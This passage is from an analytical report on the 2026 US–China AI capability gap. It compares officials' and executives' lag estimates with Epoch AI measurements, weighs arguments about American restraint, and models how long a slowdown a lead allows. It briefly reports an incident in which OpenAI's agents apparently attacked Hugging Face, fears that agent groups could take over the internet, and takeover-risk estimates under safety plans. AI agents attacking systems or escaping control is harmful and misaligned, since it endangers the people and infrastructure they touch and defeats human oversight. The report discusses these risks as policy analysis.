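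On a CNBC podcast in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said of Chinese models, "Maybe they're only a matter of months behind at this point". Gülen (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months*, quotes the sentence in full. Three days later, TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported him as suggesting that the gap would close within months. The quoted sentence doesn't support that forecast, because it describes how far behind the models were at the time.

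David Sacks gave two different figures a year apart. In June 2025, when he was the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, he said China was "maybe" three to six months behind, according to Alper's (2025) Reuters report, *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*. TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models* reports that the White House then said he had meant models, and that Chinese AI chips were one to two years behind. In June 2026, after leaving the post, he told Moriarty's network, Fox Business, that the US lead was six to nine months.

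Three other claims come from speeches or public events. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in April 2026 that American AI was three to six months ahead, according to The Edge Singapore. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put Chinese models six to 12 months behind his own company's, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities*. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, estimated the gap at "six months or so" at a Harvard forum in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

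Several prominent people have described the gap without giving a number. OpenAI's Sam Altman told reporters in August 2025 that he was worried about China but doubted that the question was as simple as who was ahead, according to Asianet Newsable. eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China’s AI Rise ‘Remarkable’* (2026) reported that he said the following February that Chinese companies were near the frontier in some areas and behind in others. That answer fits the evidence better than a single figure, since Kimi K3 led Claude Fable 5 at designing web pages but was more than seven months behind in hard mathematics. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee only that the Chinese "are behind us", Asianet Newsable reported. *US Ahead of China in AI* (2026), from the news agency IANS, reported that President Trump said on July 27, 2026 that America was leading "substantially". The lag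 on the ECI was then a little under five months, which may or may not count as substantial.

### The claims compared with the ECI

The last column of the table takes the best Chinese model available when each claim was made and shows how long before the claim an American model had first outscored it. The first three rows use Epoch AI's scores from the end of 2025, and the others use later scores.

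| Date | Speaker and position | What the speaker compared | Claimed lag | ECI lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 10, 2025 | David Sacks, White House AI adviser | Chinese and American models | 3 to 6 months | About 6 months |
| November 5, 2025 | Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia | The two countries "in AI" | "Nanoseconds" | About 7 months |
| January 16, 2026 | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | Chinese and Western models | "A matter of months" | About 9 months |
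| April 14, 2026 | Scott Bessent, Treasury Secretary | Chinese and American AI | 3 to 6 months | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Chinese models and Anthropic's | 6 to 12 months | 5 to 6 months |
| May 14, 2026 | Anthropic, policy paper | Top Chinese models and the American frontier | "At least several months" | About 6 months |
| June 8, 2026 | David Sacks, by then a former official | The two countries in AI | 6 to 9 months | About 6 months |
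| October 5, 2026 | Jake Sullivan, former national security adviser | The two countries at the frontier | About 6 months | At most 7 months |

The ECI figures are too uncertain to show that anyone's estimate was slightly wrong. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3 alone spans about four months of progress. The lag for June 2025 is especially sensitive to small changes in score. The best Chinese model at the time, an updated DeepSeek-R1, scored 141.75, half a point below OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. If it had scored slightly higher than o1, the lag would be measured from the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring and would be less than three months, so Sacks's whole range was defensible.

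Bessent's estimate looks too low, but it would have been closer six days later, when Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 and cut the lag from about eight months to five. Sullivan's estimate may be more accurate than the table suggests, because Epoch's September scores did not include GLM-5.3 or any later Chinese model.

The widest numerical range is the three to 12 months that Huxiu attributes to "Red Lines", the report by the think tank CNAS. Measured gaps have seldom fallen outside that range, so it is little help in judging how close the two countries were at any particular time. The range may be wide, however, because the gap really does differ between abilities. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests software work through a command line, "Red Lines" gives GLM-5, from February 2026, a score of 56.2%, slightly above the 54% of GPT-5.2, which was two months older, but well below the 65% of Claude Opus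 4.6. The report finds a longer lag in cyber skills. It says that GPT-5, from August 2025, could complete some fairly complex security tasks alone, whereas DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking still needed human guidance, and it forecasts that Chinese models would reach GPT-5's level sometime in 2026.

Agreement between a claim and a measurement is weak evidence for either, because leaders and officials may be repeating published estimates. Ryan Fedasiuk, in the report that Flanders-China quotes, described a lag of six to eight months as "conventional wisdom" before Kimi K3. A politician who repeats the conventional wisdom will usually be about as accurate as the analysts who produced it. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) gave Congress an estimate in April that was even less likely to be wrong, a lag of "several months or more".

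### Do the errors match the speakers' interests?

Most of the speakers had an interest in how large people think the gap is. If those interests explained their figures, chip sellers and opponents of regulation would understate the American lead, and officials defending their record would overstate it. The evidence only partly fits this pattern.

Huang is the clearest example of a leader whose claims suit his company. Nvidia loses sales when Washington restricts exports to China, and a narrow gap suggests that the restrictions have failed. Combs (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang issues China warning after victory lap in Washington*, notes that Huang made the "nanoseconds" statement after failing to persuade the Trump administration to let Nvidia sell its powerful Blackwell chips there. Huang also complained about possible new state regulations and Chinese energy subsidies for companies that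 use domestic chips. His later claim that Nvidia was generations ahead in chips also suited the company, since it reassures investors that Chinese chipmakers will not soon take its customers. In July 2026 he told Axios, in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), that Chinese models were "excellent" and that American companies should be free to use them. Open-weight models need chips to run on, so Nvidia can profit from their success whichever country makes them. But his interest doesn't make him wrong about the quality of Chinese models, and many people without chips to sell also praised Kimi K3.

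It is harder to tell whether Sacks shaped his figures to suit his policy aims, because he used both to argue against regulation. In June 2025 the Senate was considering a bill that would have tied federal broadband money to a ten-year freeze on enforcing state AI laws. According to CIO Dive, Sacks called it a "fallacy" that America's lead allowed it to do "whatever we wanted". His estimate then of three to six months was on the low side, which a desire to prevent regulation would explain. A year later his estimate of six to nine months was on the high side, although his purpose was the same and the measured lag had hardly changed. Either he was reporting what he believed each time, or he had found that he could warn about losing America's lead just as effectively with the larger figure.

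Bessent erred against his own interest by giving a US lead smaller than the measured one. The Edge Singapore reports that he had first dismissed a suggestion that China was catching up rapidly, as one would expect of a member of the administration. Trump's answer, "substantially", is also what one would expect from someone in his position, but he gave no number, so nobody can say how far it was from the truth.

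Supporters of export controls have no obvious reason to prefer a large gap or a small one, because they can cite a large gap as evidence that the controls work and a small one as a reason for Congress to tighten them. Anthropic makes both arguments in one paper, which calls the controls "incredibly successful" and says that closing their loopholes and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The Decoder notes that the paper appeared during Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating the controls.

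Two months later, Anthropic warned that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). The warning did not fit the preceding weeks, because the lag on the ECI had grown since May and stood at about seven months when the article appeared on July 16. Moonshot released Kimi K3 that same day, and the lag fell to 4.4 months, in line with the warning.

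Speakers can also serve an interest by choosing what to compare. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party and supports the controls, argued in December 2025 that China was "far behind". The committee's *Moolenaar* (2025) shows that he was referring particularly to computing power. Chinese models then lagged American ones by eight months on the ECI. Even for computing power, the size of the gap depends on what one counts. Sullivan told the Harvard audience that China produces only about 4% as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40%. If both percentages are relative to Nvidia, the American advantage is 25-fold on the first count and only 2.5-fold on the second. Sullivan, whose administration introduced many of the controls, credits the American lead largely to chips, but his estimate of the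 lead is close to the measured one.

Chinese developers make implicit claims about the gap when they publish their own test results. DeepSeek's results for V4 Pro and Z.ai's for GLM-5.2 both implied a smaller lag than CAISI found, as one would expect from companies trying to attract customers and investors. Moonshot, despite the same incentive, admitted that Kimi K3 trailed the best American models.

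Chinese firms can also gain from sounding weak if they want restricted American chips. According to Anthropic, executives at leading Chinese developers worry that a shortage of compute will leave them further behind, and one at a large cloud company called the effect of getting the chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic also has reason to quote such remarks, because they support its case for tighter controls. It attributes the opposite message, that the controls are futile, mainly to Chinese officials and state media, who want Washington to abandon them.

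The speakers' interests predict the direction of Huang's error and of the Chinese developers' test results, but not of Bessent's estimate or Sacks's second one. There are too few claims for a proper statistical test. A speaker's interest is a good reason to check a figure, but it doesn't show whether the figure is accurate.

### Forecasts of Chinese cyber skills

Amodei gave his estimate while speaking to the financial industry about Mythos Preview, which had found tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities. Anthropic was keeping them quiet because developers had fixed only a small fraction. Amodei said Chinese models would catch up in six to 12 months and that defenders had roughly that long to fix the rest.

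Amodei thus used one range for both how far behind Chinese models were and how long they would take to catch up. The range was probably too long as an estimate of the existing gap. Kimi K2.6 scored higher on the ECI than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in late November 2025, so the best Chinese model was less than six months behind Anthropic's released models. The range was reasonable as a forecast of when Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in general ability, since projections from ECI trends gave dates between late October 2026 and March 2027.

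GLM-5.3, which can build complete attacks on its own, came out about three months after Amodei's warning about cyberattacks. Chinese developers had not necessarily matched Mythos Preview by then, but a bank that had planned its repairs around his shortest estimate would have been only about halfway through that period when the model became free to download.

Sacks made a similar forecast that month, and it proved correct. He told Fox Business (*Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*) that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber capabilities "within the next six months or so". He argued against creating a strict regulator for American developers, on the grounds that the danger would come from elsewhere. Amodei's company expected much the same but asked for more government action, mainly against Chinese access to chips and American models.

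### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Anyone can test a claim about released models, at least roughly, but company leaders and officials may also know about unreleased ones. Amodei and Hassabis know what their own companies have built, and Bessent and Sacks may have seen intelligence reports while in office. That knowledge could justify a figure that differs from the public measurements, but only if the speaker was using it. When Amodei said he was comparing Chinese models with "Anthropic's models," Mythos Preview was available only to selected partners. If he was including it, that would help explain why his range was higher than the ECI lag.

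American executives also know far more about their own unreleased models than about those of Chinese companies, so they can correct the American side of the comparison more accurately than the Chinese side. They would tend to overestimate the lead if Chinese developers were also holding strong models back. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, said in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that it was "quite possible" that the Chinese had very good models in private and that Americans would be foolish to assume otherwise. He offered no evidence that such models exist, and outsiders have no good way to rule them out.

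## How is the gap used to argue for and against American restraint?

People who accept similar figures for the gap draw opposite conclusions about restraint. Moriarty reported that in June 2026 David Sacks warned that America could lose its lead of six to nine months through overregulation. Zvi Mowshowitz's best guess for Kimi K3's lag was six months, but in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) he agrees with Anthropic's Dario Amodei that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Since Sacks and Mowshowitz give almost the same figures, they must disagree about something else, such as how likely AI is to cause a disaster or how bad it would be to come second.

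### The lead is too thin to spend

The case against restraint is strongest if America's lead is narrow and losing it would be ruinous. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described such a loss in early September, a few days before Amodei called for a slowdown. He said at an event hosted by the news site Breitbart that if China "were to pull away from us on AI, then nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com report. On that view, America should make almost any other sacrifice to stay ahead.

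But "pull away" suggests a large Chinese lead, and an American delay of a few months would more likely produce a small one. To rule out even a short delay, someone has to believe that a small Chinese lead would be intolerable too. *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that House Foreign Affairs Committee chair Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks have that fear.

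A small lead could be that serious if leads tend to grow. Goldstein and Salib (2025) call this "momentum" in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, although they oppose racing. In their example, a country whose AI is 5% better than its rival's gains an extra 5% of world output, but one whose AI is 10% better gains 20%. If the leader spends those gains on better AI, it pulls further ahead.

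Epoch's measurements since 2023 show no such growth. However, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps build its successors. If he is right, these measurements may be a poor guide to how leads will change.

Kimi K3 made the American lead look even smaller. In late 2022, some experts had put the lead at three years or more. After K3 came out, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that it had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. The article lists three questions that Washington then faced, none of them about whether to slow down: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to spread American AI abroad.

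In September Samm Sacks, a Johns Hopkins researcher, called the gap "narrow and fragile", the Associated Press reported. Fragility is a weaker argument against restraint than it seems, because America would gain little by giving up safety work to protect a lead that one good Chinese release could end at any time.

Leavy (2026) makes the bluntest attack on the September proposal in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, calling a slowdown "an act of painful self-sabotage". He thinks the plan threatens both of the ways he sees to win the race: reaching superintelligence first, or making the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. Only the first depends on the capability gap.

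Some people cite the gap to argue for protecting the American lead, without arguing against restraint. Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee in April that Chinese AI was generally considered about seven months behind. He wanted new government offices to counter the theft of American AI and to carry out President Trump's mandate for "AI dominance". Better protection against theft would also help a country that had decided to slow down.

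### David Sacks's objections

Sacks has objected to safety proposals on several grounds, but only his June warning relied on the gap. Two days after Amodei's September essay, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reported a different challenge from Sacks, who asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down.

Companies have since shown that they can slow down a little without permission. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh's follow-up, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026), reports that OpenAI has disclosed that it paused training of its most capable models in September. But a company that slows down much more than its American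 rivals will lose business to them. Amodei says some of the coordination that could prevent this is legally difficult without government support.

Sacks's challenge is also hard to reconcile with his warning in June. If slowing down endangers the American lead, it does so whether or not the government orders it. He could reply that a voluntary slowdown leaves other American companies free to continue, so the national lead would depend on the company least willing to stop. That position is consistent, but it means a voluntary slowdown would protect the lead only if the American frontier did not slow.

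Sacks replied to Amodei's second essay on November 30, the day it came out. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he objected to a rule covering any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. He said this was about a hundredth of what leading models use, so the rule would burden smaller developers and favour the richest ones. Axios reported that he called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

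This objection is about competition between developers, and it would be just as strong if China were level with America or three years behind. Raising the threshold would largely answer it, but no change to the details of a law could answer the June warning.

### The lead makes caution affordable

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in June 2024. His essay series *Situational Awareness* predicted that AI would soon automate AI research and compress years of progress into one, so the most dangerous stage would pass very quickly. A country with a healthy lead could use part of it to make its systems safe during that stage, while a country in a close race would feel compelled to rush.

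He thought the outcome could depend on whether America led by two years or two months, and that two months would leave no margin for safety. He therefore wanted America to extend its lead first, above all by stopping Chinese spies from stealing the companies' secrets, and later to use some of that lead for safety.

Most measurements in 2026 put the gap at five to eight months, which is closer to his two-month case than to his two-year one. Someone who accepts his argument could reasonably conclude that America's lead isn't yet large enough to allow caution.

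In his two essays, Amodei applies similar reasoning to a slowdown that would start now. According to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026), he already considered AI an existential risk in January 2026, but thought slowing it was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on without the democracies. By September he had changed his mind. Over the same period, the Chinese lag on Epoch's index fell from about nine months to six, so a larger American lead can't have been the reason.

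Amodei's stated reasons concern the danger, and they are the faster progress since the summer and the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within six to 12 months, a group of agents that is more capable but no better behaved could take over the entire internet. He says other companies, including Anthropic, have had similar but less severe incidents.

The September essay proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible and verifiable. Amodei says a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for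 safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

As Bauschard summarises the essay, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because if they slowed more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei explicitly agrees with Bessent that this "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He thinks the Chinese projects would run risks that American companies were carefully avoiding, and that even if nothing went wrong, they would put the party in a position to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

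Anthropic's CEO also wants to widen the American lead. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes his view that measures against China could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". He expects AI to matter most geopolitically in those years.

One reason to widen the lead is that the present one doesn't provide all the time he hopes to gain. The September essay says that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. In May, he estimated the lead at six to 12 months. A slowdown limited to that lead would reach the lower end of his target only if the lead were the full 12 months.

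*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) keeps the same position on China. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls. According to Mowshowitz, the essay also argues that America has other ways to hold China back, and supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

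Most of the second essay is about American law. It proposes that government agencies, or testers they license, examine frontier models, and that the government be able to stop training runs as well as releases. Parekh reports that it would also require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. A week later, Amodei said he would support a pause only if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026).

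Anthropic's policy paper from May says that America and its allies start from "a position of great strength" and that their main task is to avoid squandering it. Anthropic meant that America should not make it easier for the Communist Party to catch up, but an opponent of Amodei's slowdown could use the same sentence against him.

Mowshowitz accepts that the lead allows time for precautions, but he thinks even the best safety practices at Anthropic are "woefully inadequate". The lead might therefore be too short for the precautions that would be needed, even if it is long enough for the ones companies now propose.

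### Why the number may not decide the matter

Several writers think the size of the gap is the wrong thing to argue about. Bauschard doubts that anyone would control AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. Amodei, Bauschard says, warns that AI could escape human control but assumes, when discussing China, that the same AI would obey whichever government owned it. If America could not control such AI either, winning the race would bring no safety.

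That is a good reason not to race towards such a system, but the gap still matters because American restraint alone protects the world less when the follower is close. If an American company holds back a dangerous design and a Chinese company builds something similar six months later, the restraint has delayed the danger by six months. If the Chinese company had been three years behind, the same decision could have delayed it by up to three years.

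Bauschard also questions how bad second place would be. He argues that drones need factories, minerals and trained engineers, none of which a better model directly supplies. He grants that China would gain a serious advantage from a system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways American systems could not detect or repair. But he argues that a claim of danger must identify a specific ability like this, and a place in a general ranking doesn't. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes the same criticism, saying that early worries about anyone misusing AI narrowed to worries about China, which would supposedly gain "unspecified advantages" by reaching AGI first.

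Goldstein and Salib accept that losing the AI race could be terrible, and argue that a close race should therefore end in a truce. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish might sensibly run if the opponent has all ten miles to go. If both start together, they should agree to cancel the race.

For example, suppose winning a race is worth 1, losing is worth −3 and cancelling is worth 0. A runner with a 95% chance of winning expects 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.8 from racing and will refuse to cancel, though their opponent would gladly do so. At 50%, a runner expects 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so cancelling is better. The two options are equal at 75%, so both runners will agree to cancel only if neither has more than a 75% chance of winning.

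In May, Bessent said that Beijing was interested in discussing AI guardrails because America was ahead, according to Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. A large lead may make the follower keener on an agreement, but it also gives the leader less reason to want one. Aschenbrenner nevertheless expected the leader to offer a deal once its victory was clear, because a desperate rival might resort to sabotage or force. A 2025 FP Analytics report cited by Bauschard similarly warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the companies' work before the advantage became permanent.

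The footrace argument only works if a truce is available. Goldstein and Salib concede that if winning and losing are the only options, both runners should run as fast as they can. The evidence on whether China would agree to a truce is mixed. Its foreign ministry objected angrily to the call in Amodei's first essay for America to curb Chinese AI, according to the Associated Press's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). In Global Times, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang called it contradictory for Amodei to seek China's cooperation while proposing restrictions on it. But that same month, the two governments agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed. The agreement is weak evidence about whether China would accept a slowdown, because a hotline doesn't slow either side's progress.

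The last group of writers cares more about who uses AI than about who has the best model. In *Are the US' AI models better than China's?*, Wu (2026), a Hong Kong venture capitalist, compares Chinese AI to Chinese air conditioners, which sold out across Europe in a heatwave because they were affordable, available and good enough. China took the same approach to solar panels, batteries and electric cars. Wu notes that the comparison is imperfect because manufacturing experience stays in China, whereas a foreign company that adapts an open-weight model keeps much of what it learns.

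If adoption matters most, a few months' delay in training the strongest models does America little harm, while rules on releasing models could do much more. Leavy reads Amodei's plan as requiring that a model have an owner who can recall it, so he fears the plan would prevent American open-weight models from competing in a field that China already leads. He notes that Alibaba's Qwen models had three billion downloads in six months.

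In *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, written days after K3's release, Thompson (2026) also wants more American open-weight models but expects the leading American companies to do well anyway. K3 costs $15 per million output tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol costs $30, but Thompson thinks K3 uses enough extra tokens to cancel its price advantage. On his account, American companies could delay a release with less fear of losing customers to K3 than the listed prices suggest.

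### What each conclusion needs besides the gap

Suppose America slows down and China does not. The slowdown is worth its cost if

r × D > q × S

Here r is how much the slowdown lowers the chance of a disaster, and D is how bad that disaster would be. The quantity q is how much the slowdown raises the chance that China takes the lead, and S is how bad that would be. The gap mostly affects q, but it also affects r because a close follower may soon build the dangerous system anyway.

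Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a slowdown lowers the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points. If America's lead is large, the slowdown raises the chance of a Chinese lead by 10 points, so it is worthwhile if a disaster would be more than twice as bad as a Chinese lead. If America's lead is small, the slowdown raises that chance by 40 points, and a disaster would have to be more than eight times as bad to justify it. Someone who thinks the disaster would be human extinction, and that America could recover from a Chinese lead, might support the slowdown in both cases. Someone who agrees with Bessent that nothing else would matter after a Chinese lead would reject it in both.

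The table gives the four possible arguments. The premises are what each argument needs, whether or not the people named have stated them.

| | Against slowing down | For slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Small gap | Any delay could put China ahead (Mast and Banks). Extra premise: even a brief second place would be ruinous, and China would not reciprocate. | Either country could lose a close race, so both should stop racing (Goldstein and Salib). Extra premise: China would reciprocate. |
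| Large gap | America has an advantage worth keeping and should not regulate it away (David Sacks). Extra premise: a disaster is unlikely, so slowing down would gain little. | America can spend part of its lead on safety (Aschenbrenner, Amodei). Extra premise: a disaster is likely enough to justify a smaller lead. |

A better measurement of the gap could change which row someone thinks applies, but it could not settle which column they should choose. People also disagree about which row describes the present. Sacks treated a lead of six to nine months as one America could easily lose, while Mowshowitz treats about the same lead as sufficient.

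Governments can do more to test whether China would reciprocate than to test the other premises. Bessent has warned about losing, but he granted in October that more cooperation with China was desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends using the existing talks to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI abilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. It describes this as creating an option for later cooperation. The preparation would not require American developers to slow down, so the government could begin it whatever the size of the gap.

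## How much time for safety work would a given lead allow?

If Chinese developers advance at America's usual pace, American developers with a seven-month lead could stop for seven months, or work at half speed for 14, before China catches up. Safety plans that rely on the existing lead would add roughly one to six months to the most dangerous stage of AI development. The plan that its authors think most likely to keep AI under control would add about five years, far longer than any measured lead.

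### A simple model of a slowdown

Suppose America leads by L months and slows down for P months. If s is the speed of American developers during the slowdown and r is the speed of Chinese developers, both relative to a normal American pace of 1, then

remaining lead = L − (r − s)P

This formula is an illustration, not a forecast. It measures the lead in months of progress at the normal pace and assumes steady progress. The value of s is 0 in a full stop and 0.5 at half speed. The examples use r = 1 unless otherwise noted, although an American slowdown might itself change the Chinese pace.

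The table applies the formula to four leads. The shortest is among the lowest calculated estimates for Kimi K3, and four months is close to K3's lag at launch on Epoch's index. Seven months is Epoch's average since 2023, and eight is CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Lead at the start | Left after a three-month full stop | Left after three months at half speed | Longest possible full stop | Longest possible time at half speed |
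|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | China ahead by 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 months | 3 months |
| 4 months | 1 | 2.5 | 4 months | 8 months |
| 7 months | 4 | 5.5 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 8 months | 5 | 6.5 | 8 months | 16 months |

With a seven-month lead, American developers could stop for seven months or work at half speed for fourteen before China caught up. Either slowdown can delay American development of a given dangerous ability by seven months. The choice depends on what safety researchers need. A full stop lets them study the same models throughout, while half speed gives them more calendar time but the models keep changing.

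### A wait before every new model

Amodei has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model is allowed to help build the next one. This wait would use up some of the lead with every generation of models. In the worst case, all development would stop during the wait, and a company that normally takes four months per generation would take about six with a 60-day wait and seven with a 90-day wait. The table shows how many months of progress such a company would lose each year.

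| Normal time per generation | Lost per year with a 60-day wait | Lost per year with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 6 months | 7.2 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 5.1 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 4 months |
| 12 months | 1.7 months | 2.4 months |

The progress lost to a 90-day wait depends heavily on which models count as a new generation. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI followed GPT-5 with six numbered updates in eleven months, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6. The company could lose more than half a year of progress annually if every such update triggered the wait, but would lose much less if only large improvements did.

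Developers would also lose less time in practice because they could keep working with their older models during the wait. If they worked at half their normal speed, a company with four-month generations and a 60-day wait for each one would lose 2.4 months a year instead of four.

A single pause uses up part of the lead once, but a repeated wait uses up more of it every year unless China adopts one too. If the waits used up four months of the lead each year, a four-month lead would last one year and an eight-month lead would last two.

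### Why the forward-looking gap sets the limit

If American developers stopped completely, the time available for safety work would be the forward-looking gap, which is how long Chinese developers would take to reach the current American level. People usually quote the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago American developers were at the current Chinese level. The two are equal only if Chinese developers cover the distance as fast as American developers did.

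In Epoch AI's scores from September 1, Kimi K3 was just over five points below Claude Fable 5, and the backward-looking gap was 5.9 months. If American developers had stopped at Fable 5's level, the time available for safety work could have been very different from 5.9 months, because it would have depended on how fast Chinese developers improved their models, which has varied a great deal.

| Period used to estimate the Chinese pace | Best Chinese score, points gained per year | Time needed to reach Fable 5 |
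|---|---|---|
| July to December 2025 | 4.8 | 12.8 months |
| January 2025 to July 2026 | 11.9 | 5.2 months |
| December 2025 to July 2026 | 17.5 | 3.5 months |

The last two periods end on the day Moonshot released K3, so they probably overstate the Chinese pace slightly. Even so, a planner who expected 5.9 months might have had only three and a half months, or might have had more than twice as long as expected.

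Unreleased models would lengthen the time available. If American developers stopped training with an internal model five points better than Fable 5, Chinese developers would need to gain about ten points to match it. At 11.9 points a year, that would take about ten months. The extra time is useful only if Chinese developers can't steal the internal model.

### What measurement error does to the answer

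Estimates of the lead are uncertain by at least two or three months. The 90% interval for K3's score spans about four months of progress, and Epoch AI's interval for Fable 5, from 159.3 to 165.8, spans five and a half. If the two errors were independent, the gap between the models could be anywhere from about one to eight months. The true range is probably narrower, because Epoch estimates both scores from many of the same benchmarks.

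An error of this size matters most when the lead is short. If the measured lead is four months and could be off by three months in either direction, the true lead is between one month and seven. A three-month stop could leave China two months ahead or America four months ahead. If the measured lead is eight months, with the same error, America would still be at least two months ahead after the same stop.

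The probability of losing the lead is a more useful guide to how long a stop should last than the extremes of the estimated lead. Suppose the measured lead is four months, with a 90% interval of plus or minus 2.5 months and normally distributed errors. A three-month stop would then have about a one in four chance of losing the lead. To reduce that chance to one in 20, developers could stop for at most a month and a half. If the measured lead were seven months with the same margin of error, a three-month stop would have less than a 1% chance of losing it.

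A planner who is cautious about losing the lead would therefore start from the low end of the range. Developers can extend a stop if new tests show that the lead remains, but they can't recover months they have already given up. Stopping for a month at a time and then testing again would use more of the lead without much extra risk. Some risk would remain, because a single release can close much of the gap at once, as K3 did in July.

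However, using the low end guards only against the risk of losing the lead to China. Someone who thinks an uncontrollable AI is the greater danger would worry more about ending a stop too soon, and might accept a higher chance of losing the lead.

### How faster progress changes the value of a month

A lead of a given number of months now represents a larger capability gap than it used to. Epoch AI finds that progress on its index became 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon shows a 40% acceleration that October. At the frontier's present pace of 14 points a year, a seven-month lead equals about eight points, compared with three and a half at the earlier pace of six points a year.

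AI that speeds up its own development could increase this effect. Suppose it triples the speed of American research, and Chinese developers go through the same acceleration seven months later. Once American developers have worked at the faster pace for seven months, their lead is still seven calendar months, but it now contains 21 months of progress at the earlier pace.

The lead would run out much sooner if both countries sped up together, for example because Chinese spies stole the model that made the acceleration possible. In the formula, r would then be 3, so a lead worth seven months at the earlier pace would allow a full stop of only 2.3 months. Each month's delay in starting a slowdown would also let the frontier advance by what would have been three months of progress at that pace.

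The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, considers far greater accelerations in *AI 2040*, a policy scenario it published in July 2026. According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), AI research in the scenario's unrestrained race runs at five times today's speed in early 2030, 25 times by the middle of the year and at least 250 times by the end. A developer six months ahead in mid-2030 would be doing research five times as fast as its follower.

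Faster research can also mean faster safety work, which is a reason to save the lead for later. A one-month pause today gives human researchers a month with today's AI tools, but the same pause might produce several months' worth of safety work once AI can do most of the research. Waiting is risky, though, because the lead may have shrunk by then and the AI may already be unsafe to rely on.

### What safety plans would do with the lead

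In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, set out Plans A to D, which differ in how hard the world tries to prevent an AI takeover. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Plan D as roughly today's world, in which perhaps ten people inside each company try to put safety measures in place, and Plan A as a world in which a strong international agreement slows development. Greenblatt tentatively put the risk of takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A, although he now expects Plan A to reduce the risk by less.

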